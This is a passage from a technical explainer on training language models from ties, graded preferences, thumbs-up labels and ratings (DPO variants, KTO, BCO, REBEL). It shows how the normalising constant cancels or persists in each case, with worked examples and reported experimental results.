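P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2)) and P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(first wins).

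The rewards enter both models only through d, so both are shift-invariant. The parameters α and ν describe how readily the labeller declares ties and don't involve Z(x).

Chen and colleagues chose the parameters so that equally good responses tie half the time, which requires α = log 3 and ν = 1. At ν = 1, the Davidson model's denominator is (1 + e^(−d/2))², so the model is equivalent to taking two independent Bradley-Terry votes, each with half the reward gap, and declaring a tie if they disagree.

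| Comparison | Model | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and A (d = 2) | Rao-Kupper | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 |
| C and A (d = 2) | Davidson | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |
| C and B (d = 1) | Rao-Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| C and B (d = 1) | Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.142 |

Discarding ties is safe if the labellers follow the Davidson model, but not if they follow Rao-Kupper. Under Davidson, the remaining votes for C and A still have odds of e², so ordinary DPO finds the correct gap of 2. Under Rao-Kupper, the odds are 16.5 to 1, and DPO fits a gap of 2.8. Keeping the ties and assigning their winners at random makes the gap too small, at 1.6 under Rao-Kupper and 1.0 under Davidson.

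Training on a tie pulls the gap towards zero under both models. At a gap of 2, the pull is 0.668 under Rao-Kupper and 0.231 under Davidson, on the scale where DPO's weight runs from 0 to 1.

### What happened when DPO learned from ties

Chen and colleagues tested both models on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring versions as a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores as a tied pair. They obtained about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. For summarisation, they trained a model with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each prompt as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the pairs.

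Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response labelled as the winner, reduced performance at almost every level of KL divergence and kept the policy closer to the reference policy. Chen and colleagues explain that the policy stays closer because, if each response in a pair wins half the time, the best implicit reward gap is zero, so the policy should keep the reference policy's odds between them.

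The same data did not cause this harm when used with the tie models. The resulting policies performed similarly to DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence. They also became better at telling ties from clear preferences. The table shows results on held-out Chinese-to-English pairs with β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues classified each pair by the outcome with the highest probability under the tie model.

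| Training | Classification rule | Accuracy on clear pairs | Accuracy on tied pairs | Gap on tied pairs (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao-Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Rao-Kupper, all pairs | Rao-Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Davidson, all pairs | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

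The large standard deviation for ordinary DPO means that the model often strongly favoured one of two translations of nearly equal quality. The tie models removed most of these arbitrary preferences but were less accurate on pairs with a clear winner.

No person declared any of these ties, so the experiments don't test whether human ties follow either model. They do show that the losses can use near-equal pairs.

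### "Much better" and "slightly better"

Some developers ask how much better the preferred response is. Meta's labellers for Llama 2 chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use such grades to require a larger gap when the preference is stronger. Their loss is

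−log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) − Δ),

where Δ is an offset that grows with the difference in quality. With Gumbel noise, σ(d − Δ) is the probability that the perceived gap exceeds Δ. If the offset is the same for every pair, this is the Rao-Kupper formula for a win. The constant cancels because the offset comes from the labeller's grades or an external scorer and never from the policy.

The offset in the main experiments is the logarithm of the difference between two scores. For summaries rated from 1 to 7, a one-point difference gives an offset of log 1 = 0, which is equivalent to ordinary DPO, and a six-point difference gives log 6 ≈ 1.79.

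The loss makes only partial use of a grade, because it always falls as the gap widens. Even training on "slightly better" therefore never narrows a gap that has become too large. A fuller model would add a second threshold to Rao-Kupper. Suppose, for simplicity, that labellers never declare ties and say "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds 2. They then call the first response "slightly better" with probability σ(d) − σ(d − 2), which is highest at d = 1. Training on that judgement would reduce a gap of 3 and increase a gap of 0.5. This model is also shift-invariant, since it uses only d.

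Amini and colleagues found that the offset helped most when data were scarce. They trained models with many values of β and identified the runs with the best trade-offs between high reward and low KL divergence. When the task was to make film reviews more positive, the offset version produced 100% of these runs with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000. When the task was to reduce toxic text, it produced 100% with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. On the two smaller toxicity datasets, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it almost by half.

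The evidence from human grades is weaker. GPT-4 compared summaries from the two methods on 100 prompts at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's word choices are. It chose the offset version 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about five percentage points, so only the 62% result is clearly different from an even split.

### "Both are bad"

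Suppose that the interface has a button for "both are bad". A simple model treats the button as a third option with a fixed reward t, the standard that a response has to compete with:

P(both are bad) = e^t / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^t).

Adding 10 to both responses' rewards makes the button less attractive, because t does not move with them. The model is therefore not shift-invariant. Substituting the implicit rewards and dividing through by Z(x)^β gives

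P(both are bad) = e^(t − β log Z(x)) / (e^(r̂₁) + e^(r̂₂) + e^(t − β log Z(x))).

The constant has moved from the responses' terms to the standard. The table shows the effect for C and A, with t = 0 and β = 1.

| Values used for C and A | C better | A better | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 2 and 0 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Rewards −3 and −5 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.947 |
| Implicit rewards 0.973 and −1.027, constant omitted | 0.661 | 0.089 | 0.250 |

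The first two rows have the same reward gap and the same optimal policy, but labellers would press the button in 11% of cases in one and 95% in the other. The third row shows that a loss without the constant would predict 25% instead of the true 11%. Fitting the policy to these votes with that loss would distort its probabilities, as would fitting it directly to any other absolute judgement, such as a thumbs-down.

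Under this model, developers can still drop the "both are bad" votes and train on the remaining comparisons with ordinary DPO, because the odds of C against A are e² in every row.

Recording those votes as ties would keep the cancellation but distort the fitted rewards. With rewards of −3 and −5, about 95% of the votes would become ties. Fitting the Davidson model with ν = 1 to the resulting data would give a reward gap of 0.16 between C and A instead of 2. The policy would learn that the two answers are almost equally good, although the labellers said only that neither was good enough.

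## What happens when each response only gets a thumbs up or down?

A thumbs up or down, like a vote for "both are bad", compares a response with a standard. The label concerns only one response, so there is no second reward to subtract and the normalising constant does not cancel. Methods that train on such labels must estimate the constant, replace it, or find a second label on the same prompt.

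### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose a labeller gives a thumbs up with probability

P(thumbs up) = σ(r(x,y) − c),

where c is the labeller's threshold. A response with reward c gets a thumbs up half the time. Adding 10 to every reward would make a thumbs up almost certain, so the model is not shift-invariant. Writing the reward as the implicit reward plus the constant gives

P(thumbs up) = σ(r̂(x,y) + β log Z(x) − c).

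β log Z(x) varies between prompts, even when their answers have the same rewards, so a developer can't merge it with c and fit the two as a single number. For example, the three answers to a second prompt, "Why are sunsets red?", also have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy answers this question better, giving these answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With β = 1, log Z is 1.550 for the sunset question and 1.027 for the sky question. The table uses a threshold of c = 1.

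| Answer | Reward | P(thumbs up) | Implicit reward, sky | Implicit reward, sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0.269 | −1.027 | −1.550 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.500 | −0.027 | −0.550 |
| Best | 2 | 0.731 | 0.973 | 0.450 |

Labellers approve of the best answer to each question equally often, but the implicit rewards of these two answers differ by 0.523. To predict the labels from the implicit rewards, we have to subtract a different number for each question: −0.027 for the sky question and −0.550 for the sunset question.

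Fitting one shared threshold anyway distorts the policy. If labellers judge all six answers equally often, the best shared threshold is about −0.26. The fitted policy gives the best sky answer a probability of about 0.59 instead of the optimal 0.53, because it changes too much where the reference policy was poor. It gives the best sunset answer about 0.73 instead of 0.78, because it changes too little where the reference policy was already good.

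A smaller β narrows the difference in this example, because both constants approach the highest reward, 2. At β = 0.1, they are 1.839 and 1.931. But prompts also differ in how good their best answers are. If the best available answer to a hard question has a reward of −3, the constant for that question is at most −3 for any β. Users would give nearly every answer a thumbs down. With a shared threshold, these ratings would count as evidence against each answer, even though no better answer is available.

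### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

The best-known method for learning from thumbs up or down labels is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues based on prospect theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed this theory to describe how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they weight a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

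KTO treats the implicit reward as the outcome. Its reference point z₀ is the KL divergence KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) for the prompt. The loss on one labelled response is

- λ_D [1 − σ(r̂(x,y) − βz₀)] for a thumbs up, and
- λ_U [1 − σ(βz₀ − r̂(x,y))] for a thumbs down.

The weights λ_D for thumbs-up (desirable) responses and λ_U for thumbs-down (undesirable) responses both equal 1 by default. When one label is much rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the thumbs-up labels have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the thumbs-down labels. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, that means λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15.

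Training moves a response's implicit reward above a reference point if it got a thumbs up, and below it if it got a thumbs down. In DPO, the rejected response's implicit reward serves as the reference point. KTO has no rejected response, so it uses the average implicit reward over all the responses the policy might generate. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this average keeps training from raising probabilities indiscriminately. If the policy moves away from the reference policy without learning what made a response good, the KL divergence rises, and the average with it, so the loss doesn't improve.

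KTO's loss uses 1 − σ where DPO's uses −log σ, so the two losses weight surprising labels very differently. Suppose a response with a thumbs up has an implicit reward 5 below the reference point. Its gradient weight would be 0.993 under a logarithmic loss, but under KTO it is σ(5)σ(−5) = 0.007, so the response has almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled data, but acknowledge that examples that are merely hard to learn may also have little effect.

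### What an exact reference point would do

The KL divergence is the policy's average log-ratio over its own responses, so βz₀ is the policy's average implicit reward. At the optimal policy, each implicit reward equals the reward minus β log Z(x), and so does their average. Subtracting one from the other gives

r̂(x,y) − βz₀ = [r(x,y) − β log Z(x)] − [mean reward of π* − β log Z(x)]

= r(x,y) − (mean reward of π*).

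The constant cancels when the KL divergence is subtracted from the implicit reward. For C, the best answer to the sky question, the implicit reward is 0.973 and the divergence is 0.323, so the difference is 0.650. Subtracting the mean reward under π*, 1.350, from C's reward of 2 also gives 0.650. This calculation doesn't require computing Z, though estimating the divergence would take many samples from the policy.

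Using an exact z₀ therefore assumes that labellers compare each answer with the average quality of the policy's answers to the same question. This model is shift-invariant because the average, unlike the fixed threshold c, moves with the rewards. On the sunset question, the mean reward under π* is 1.742, so the best answer is only 0.258 above the reference point. A labeller with a fixed threshold would approve of the two best answers equally often, but one who had come to expect good answers about sunsets would approve of the second less often.

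Nor does the cancellation prove that KTO reaches π*. It shows what the quantities inside the loss equal if the policy is already optimal, but not that training would lead there or stay there. The shape of the loss suggests otherwise. If a fraction p of the labels on a response are thumbs up and both weights are 1, the average loss is

p + (1 − 2p) σ(r̂ − βz₀).

If p, the probability of a thumbs up, is above one half, KTO's expected loss falls steadily as the implicit reward rises. If p is below one half, the loss falls steadily as the reward decreases. A logarithmic loss is lowest where the predicted frequency matches the observed one, whereas KTO's loss responds only to which label is in the majority and how large that majority is.

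In the sky example, labellers with c = 1 approve of A, B and C 26.9%, 50% and 73.1% of the time, respectively. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer, each answer gets equally many labels, and z₀ is exact at every step. KTO's update still makes C more likely at π*, where C's probability is 0.529, and at every later point. With unlimited training, the policy would therefore always answer C, whatever the value of β. In practice, developers stop long before that, usually after one pass through the data, and the policy depends partly on when they stop.

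Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's tendency to favour the majority a strength. They prove that when people disagree about two responses, DPO's optimal policy can favour the one the minority prefers. With β = 1, suppose 60% of people prefer the first response and the reference policy gives it 20% of the time. The optimal DPO policy then gives it 27% of the time, while a KTO update with equal weights always moves probability towards the first response. But 27% is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which balances a slight preference against a reference policy that strongly favours the other response. Whether KTO improves on this depends on whether one wants to optimise that objective.

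### The reference point used in practice

KTO as people run it does not use the exact divergence, because sampling from the policy during training is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take a small batch of m labelled examples and pair each prompt with the next example's response, so that the sky question might get an answer about sunsets. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero:

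ẑ₀ = max(0, (1/m) Σ_i log[π_θ(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i)]),

where the last prompt gets the first response. They avoid the matching responses because people often chose these as especially good or bad examples, which gives them unusually large log-ratios.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. It uses responses to other prompts, which are not samples from the policy. The zero floor pushes the estimate up, while a policy that has learned to avoid bad responses after any prompt can push it down. They defend the bias by arguing that people also judge by the examples that come easily to mind. They suggest skipping the calculation and setting ẑ₀ to zero when the reference policy has already learned to imitate the same thumbs-up responses.

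At the optimal policies, the expression left inside the loss is r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − βẑ₀. Every example in the batch gets the same ẑ₀, so it cannot cancel the normalising term β log Z(x), which differs between prompts. The best sky and sunset answers are still 0.523 apart, as they were with a single threshold.

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch. Their rival method learns a separate value for each prompt and beat KTO in their tests. Their objection applies to the usual implementation of KTO but not to KTO as defined, where z₀ is specific to each prompt and removes that prompt's constant at π*. Ethayarajh and colleagues never state the assumption, but a shared offset can stand in for β log Z(x) only if the prompts in the batch have similar constants.

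In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt can produce different values in KTO's sense, provided that the reference point stays fixed. Such reward functions are equivalent under DPO. With a reference point of 1 and β = 1 in KTO's value function, C's value is σ(2 − 1) = 0.731 if the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and σ(12 − 1) = 0.99998 if they are 10, 11 and 12.

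The theorem is correct, but it depends on the reference point staying fixed. If the reference point were the policy's mean reward, it would also rise by 10, and C's value would not change. The theorem therefore describes labellers with a fixed standard, whose labels contain information that comparisons lack. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why human judges favoured KTO over DPO more clearly than GPT-4 did. That seems doubtful, because a policy trained with KTO cannot store the extra information. Its implicit reward is always the member of the class whose normalising constant is one, as is DPO's.

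### How well KTO works

Despite these gaps in the theory, KTO did well in its first tests. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared it with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each comparison into one thumbs up and one thumbs down to train KTO. After the usual imitation stage, KTO performed about as well as DPO. Without that stage, it did better than DPO on all three Llama models, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

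Splitting comparisons leaves two responses to every prompt, which might help KTO indirectly. The KTO paper therefore also reports a test in which a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model was trained on only one response from each pair. The table shows the results of this test and of two changes to the loss.

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BBH (varied reasoning) | MMLU (general knowledge) | HumanEval (programming) |
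|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 |
| KTO with −log σ instead of 1 − σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 |

With half the data and no pairs, KTO scored 10 points above DPO on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Removing z₀ lowered KTO's score by 4 points there and 3.6 on BBH, while switching to a logarithmic loss lowered it by 11 and 9.4. KTO's advantage in this experiment thus seems to come mostly from the shape of its loss, which discounts surprising labels, and less from the reference point z₀. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests the test had about 200 questions. If so, the standard error is around 3.5 points, and the 4-point drop from removing z₀ could be due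 to chance.

A second test used Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's own answers 60.0% of the time after DPO, 65.2% after KTO, and 63.1% after KTO with one response per prompt, which left 72% less data. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±3.7 points, so the one-response result is no worse than DPO's but not clearly better. The difference was larger with human judges, who preferred the model's answers 72.9% of the time after KTO on the full data and 62.1% after DPO. In another experiment, Llama-7B trained with KTO still outperformed the DPO version after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the thumbs-up examples and gave the rest more weight.

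Later comparisons are less one-sided. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three code models on programs that had passed or failed automatic tests. They tested each model on seven benchmarks, giving 21 comparisons. KTO scored higher than DPO in seven, DPO scored higher in six, and they tied in eight. No difference exceeded 2.4 percentage points. The three models had already been trained extensively, which left little room for improvement. The data also had at most one passing and one failing program per problem, so the experiment is weak evidence about prompts with a single labelled response.

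Researchers now often use KTO with machine-generated labels, and sometimes apply it to parts of a response. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) labelled both the final answer to a mathematics problem and each reasoning step as right or wrong. Accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 53.4% to 63.2%. Nechnech and colleagues did the same for the individual functions in a program, and raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on a hard programming benchmark from 11.5% with ordinary KTO to 12.8%.

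Labels on parts of a response make the constant harder to handle. As with single tokens, the implicit reward of a step leaves out the change in the best attainable value. That change depends on the step's content, so even an exact constant for each prompt would not account for it. The gains from step labels are evidence that finer feedback helps, but they don't show that these methods recover the optimal policy.

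### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from the simplest possible approach, which is to train the policy as a classifier that predicts the label. The implicit reward serves as the log-odds of a thumbs up. For a thumbs-up response with implicit reward a and a thumbs-down response with implicit reward b, the classifier's loss is

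−log σ(a) − log σ(−b) = log(1 + e^(−(a−b)) + e^(−a) + e^b).

The DPO loss for the same pair is log(1 + e^(−(a−b))). The classifier's loss is larger because of the last two terms, so it is an upper bound on the DPO loss. Lowering this bound limits how high the DPO loss can be, but the two losses can have their minima at different policies, so Jung and colleagues go too far in concluding that training the classifier implicitly minimises the DPO loss. With C up and A down at the optimal policy for the sky question, the DPO loss is 0.127 and the bound is 0.627, almost five times as high.

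To tighten the bound, they subtract a number δ from every implicit reward, which they call a reward shift. The DPO loss does not change, because δ cancels in the difference. The two extra terms become e^(−(a−δ)) and e^(b−δ), and their sum is smallest when δ = (a + b)/2, the midpoint between the two implicit rewards. Substituting the midpoint gives

−2 log σ((a − b)/2),

which depends only on the difference. With a separate δ for each pair, the constant would therefore cancel. But this loss is still not DPO's. If C is the response with the thumbs up in 88.1% of such pairs, the loss is lowest at a gap of 4, twice the true gap. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem: estimating a new constant from every two observations biases the quantity of interest, however many pairs there are.

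In practice, Jung and colleagues use a single δ for all prompts, halfway between the average implicit rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. This brings back the problem with a shared threshold, because the midpoint differs between prompts. The midpoint between the best and worst answers is −0.027 for the sky question and −0.550 for the sunset question.

The method's second component helps here, though Jung and colleagues introduced it for another reason. Their bound assumes that both kinds of label cover the same prompts, whereas a model that writes well but codes badly will collect its thumbs up on writing tasks and its thumbs down on coding tasks. They therefore multiply the loss on each thumbs-down response by an estimate of

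P(thumbs up | x) / P(thumbs down | x),

which comes from a small classifier that sees only the prompt. A coding prompt that rarely gets a thumbs up has a low ratio, so each thumbs down on it counts for little.

With one label weighted this way, the policy learns log-odds of r(x,y) − c minus the logarithm of the weight, and that logarithm is the prompt's overall log-odds of a thumbs up. For the loss to fit the optimal policy with a single δ, the difference between β log Z(x) and the overall log-odds must now be the same for every prompt, but β log Z(x) itself can vary. The table shows both quantities, assuming β = 1, c = 1, exact weights, and responses from the reference policy. The third prompt is a harder version of the sky question with every reward lowered by 3.

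| Prompt | log Z | Log-odds of a thumbs up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1.027 | −0.279 | 1.306 |
| Sunset | 1.550 | 0.279 | 1.271 |
| Harder sky question | −1.973 | −3.008 | 1.035 |

The weights remove most of the variation in the constant, because users rarely approve of any response to a prompt when even the best answers are poor. The correction is approximate and depends on β. At β = 0.1, the value Jung and colleagues use, the weights reduce the difference between the two sky questions from 3 to 0.27 but increase the difference between the sky and sunset questions from 0.09 to 0.47. The weights compensate well for a prompt's difficulty and less well for how often the reference policy already gives the best answer.

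Jung and colleagues built a test from a dataset of one model's responses, each scored for helpfulness. They counted a score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on GPT-3.5's responses and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3.5's.

| Training | Win rate against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Classifier only | 12.2% |
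| With the reward shift | 13.8% |
| With the prompt weights | 14.8% |
| With both | 16.2% |

The increases are small, and there are no error bars. KTO failed to improve the same small model on two of three datasets of this kind, while the full method improved it on all three. On ordinary comparison data split into thumbs up and thumbs down, the classifier with the reward shift performed about as well as DPO. In their 2025 published version, Jung and colleagues report consistent gains across four base models and three datasets.

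### One thumbs up and one thumbs down on the same prompt

Binary labels also offer an exact way to remove the constant, but it requires two labelled responses to the same prompt. Suppose a labeller judges y₁ and y₂ separately, with the same threshold c, and gives a thumbs up to one and a thumbs down to the other. There are two ways this can happen:

P(y₁ up, y₂ down) = σ(r₁ − c) σ(c − r₂),

P(y₂ up, y₁ down) = σ(r₂ − c) σ(c − r₁).

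For the logistic function, σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z. Dividing the first probability by the second therefore gives

e^(r₁ − c) × e^(c − r₂) = e^(r₁ − r₂).

Given that exactly one of the two responses got a thumbs up, the probability that it was y₁ is σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The threshold and the constant β log Z(x) both cancel, so the ordinary DPO loss applies to the pair, with the thumbs-up response as the preferred one.

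For C and A with c = 1, the four possible outcomes are as follows.

| Labels | Probability | Use |
|---|---|---|
| C up, A down | 0.534 | Counts as "C is better" |
| A up, C down | 0.072 | Counts as "A is better" |
| Both up | 0.197 | Discard |
| Both down | 0.197 | Discard |

Among the pairs with different labels, C has the thumbs up in 0.534/(0.534 + 0.072) = 88.1% of cases, the same rate at which it would win a direct comparison. A higher threshold would produce more pairs with two thumbs down and change the number of usable pairs, but this percentage would stay the same.

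The Danish statistician Georg Rasch used the same idea in the 1960s to analyse test results. In his model, a pupil answers a question correctly with probability σ(ability − difficulty). Given the pupil's total score, the pattern of right and wrong answers no longer depends on ability, so one can compare the questions without knowing the pupils' abilities. Here the responses correspond to the questions, and the prompt-only term to ability.

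Rasch's method also works for more than two labelled responses. If m of k responses to a prompt got a thumbs up, the probability that they were a particular set of m is e raised to the sum of that set's rewards, divided by the sum of the same expression over all sets of m responses. Every set contains m rewards, so each term includes the same factor e^(mβ log Z(x)), which cancels. If two of the three sky answers got a thumbs up, the probability that they were B and C is e³/(e³ + e² + e) = 0.665.

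This result requires the curve to be logistic, whereas the cancellation for direct comparisons works with any curve that depends on the reward difference. With a normal curve instead, the odds that C gets a thumbs up and A a thumbs down, rather than the reverse, are 28 to 1 if the threshold is 1 but 43 to 1 if it is 0.

The two labels must also share a threshold. Suppose half of all users have a threshold of 0 and the other half a threshold of 2. If one user labels both responses, the odds are still e², or 7.4 to 1. If two randomly chosen users each label one response, the odds fall to about 5 to 1, and DPO would fit a gap of 1.6 instead of 2. The normalising constant cancels in both cases, but in the second, the variation in users' thresholds makes the gap between the responses look smaller than it is.

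A greater practical limit is that a chat product usually shows one response per prompt and gets at most one label on it, so the data contain no pairs. Richemond and colleagues find the same limit with a different loss, where removing the value term requires at least two responses per prompt. Pairs are available when users ask for a second answer and rate both, or when developers generate several responses and check them automatically. Nechnech and colleagues' passing and failing programs are an example of automatic checking, although a deterministic test shows which program is better but not by how much.

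## How can star ratings and numerical scores be used if the constant stays?

A star rating or numerical score shows how good a response is, not just whether it passes a threshold or is better than another response. But β log Z(x) stays in the loss, as it does for a thumbs up. Researchers have found several ways to train on ratings despite this, but each needs something besides a single rating, such as a second score for the same prompt, an extra network or an automatic scorer.

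### Where the constant enters

In the simplest model of a numerical score, the score s equals the reward plus random noise that averages zero. The usual loss for such data is the squared error (s − r(x,y))². Writing the reward as the implicit reward plus the constant gives

(s − r̂(x,y) − β log Z(x))².

Suppose a developer leaves out the last term and fits the implicit rewards directly to the scores. If the answers to "Why is the sky blue?" score 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, a perfect fit needs probabilities of 0.5e⁰ = 0.5, 0.3e¹ = 0.815 and 0.2e² = 1.478. These add up to 2.793, which is Z, but probabilities must add up to 1, so no policy can fit the scores exactly and training can only approximate them. The table shows the policy with the lowest loss when each answer gets the same number of scores.

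| Scores of A, B, C | Fitted probabilities, constant omitted | Optimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.247, 0.323, 0.430 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.319, 0.332, 0.349 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |

Adding 10 to every score nearly erases the differences between the answers' probabilities. All three implicit rewards are then far below the scores, so the loss depends mostly on the sum of the log-probabilities, which is largest when the probabilities are equal.

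Star ratings need a different model because the step from one star to two may not mean the same as the step from four to five. An ordered-category model gives the labeller four thresholds, c₁ to c₄, in increasing order:

P(more than k stars) = σ(r(x,y) − c_k).

This model is the thumbs-up model with four thresholds instead of one. Substituting the implicit reward gives σ(r̂(x,y) + β log Z(x) − c_k), so the constant shifts all four thresholds by the same amount, which varies between prompts.

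Let the thresholds be −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The best answers to the sky question and to "Why are sunsets red?" both have a reward of 2, so each gets 3.74 stars on average. Without the constants, the optimal policies' implicit rewards would predict 2.98 stars for the sky answer and 2.58 for the sunset answer.

### Strict and lenient raters

Raters also differ in how generous they are. If b is a rater's personal leniency, the score becomes

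s = r̂(x,y) + β log Z(x) + b + noise.

When one rater scores two answers to the same prompt, b cancels in the difference along with β log Z(x), but b does not cancel when the scores come from different raters. For example, a strict rater with b = −1 and a lenient rater with b = 1 give C and A, respectively, the same average score of 1, although the rewards differ by 2.

A rater's leniency can be easier to estimate than the normalising constant, because one rater often scores many responses. A developer can subtract each rater's average score, but this treats a rater who happened to see poor responses as strict. If raters see prompts and responses at random, leniency only adds noise to the squared error.

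However, users of a chat product choose their own prompts. If programmers are stricter than other users, good programming answers will get low scores. A constant fitted separately for each prompt absorbs the average leniency of the people who ask it, which does no harm because that average depends only on the prompt.

### Turning ratings into pairs

If a prompt has two rated responses, the developer can treat the higher-rated one as preferred and train with DPO. This requires only that the ratings put the responses in the right order. The conversion discards the size of the gap, so five stars against one counts the same as five against four. It also discards the overall level, so a pair of excellent answers counts the same as a pair of poor ones. Ties are usually discarded entirely.

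The DPO loss contains no constant, but the fitted gap can still depend on how high the rewards are. Under the ordered-category model above, C gets more stars than A 71.1% of the time, fewer 14.2% of the time, and the same number otherwise. Without the ties, the odds that C is rated above A are 5.0 to 1, so DPO fits a gap of 1.6 instead of 2. If every reward is 3 lower, the same procedure fits a gap of 1.9.

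A different model of stars makes the cancellation exact. It extends the model that Rasch used for test results, and psychologists call it the rating scale model. Instead of modelling the chance of exceeding each threshold, it models the odds between neighbouring ratings:

P(k + 1 stars) / P(k stars) = e^(r(x,y) − c_k).

Moving up from k stars to j therefore multiplies the probability by e^((j − k) r(x,y)) and by a factor that depends only on the thresholds. Suppose one response got j stars and the other k, with j greater than k. The threshold factors are the same whichever response got the higher rating, so they cancel. The odds that it was y₁ are

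e^((j − k)(r₁ − r₂)).

Both the normalising constant and the rater's leniency cancel. The loss is the DPO loss with the implicit reward difference multiplied by the number of stars between the ratings. If one of C and A gets four stars and the other gets three, the odds that C got the four are e², or 7.4 to 1. If the ratings are five and one, the odds that C got the five are e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. Ordinary DPO treats these two splits as equal evidence.

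### Fitting the differences between scores

With numerical scores, one can keep the gap and fit it directly. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, begin with the squared error on a single score and subtract two responses to remove Z(x):

[(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) − (r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂))]².

If C scores 2 and A scores 0, this loss is lowest when their implicit rewards differ by 2. Under DPO, training on a single "C is better" label would keep widening the gap. As with DPO, a policy that matches every gap must be π*.

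The method needs two scored responses per prompt, on a scale where equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. It discards only the level of the scores. To see how much information this is, let e₁ and e₂ be the errors on the two responses when each is fitted separately. Then

e₁² + e₂² = ½(e₁ − e₂)² + ½(e₁ + e₂)².

The constant cancels in the first term but stays in the second, which REBEL leaves out. This discards half of the information when each prompt has two scores. If each prompt had ten, centring the scores on their average would discard only a tenth.

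REBEL normally runs in rounds. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the updated policy becomes the reference policy for the next round. Repeated rounds weaken the penalty. Matrenok and colleagues show that, if the reward stays the same, N rounds with coefficient β have the same optimal policy as one round with β/N.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the size of the gap helps by training models to summarise Reddit posts. One of their baselines also used fresh responses and the same reward model, but turned each score difference into a preference and applied the DPO loss. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones.

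| Model size | DPO, fixed human comparisons | DPO loss, fresh responses | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

Using the gap instead of a label raised the win rate by 7 or 8 points. Part of this increase may be because REBEL also moved slightly further from the reference policy. Its KL divergence was 32.6 against 29.7 for the smaller model and 29.0 against 28.1 for the larger one.

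The advantage was smaller in a test on general chat. Gao and colleagues generated five responses to each prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept the two that a reward model scored highest and lowest. DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on the same pairs. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges answers, REBEL won 48.3% of comparisons and DPO won 44.9% after a correction for length. Without the correction, the figures were 41.8% and 41.6%. In later tests by Matrenok and colleagues, described below, REBEL mostly did worse than DPO.

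### Learning the constant with a second network

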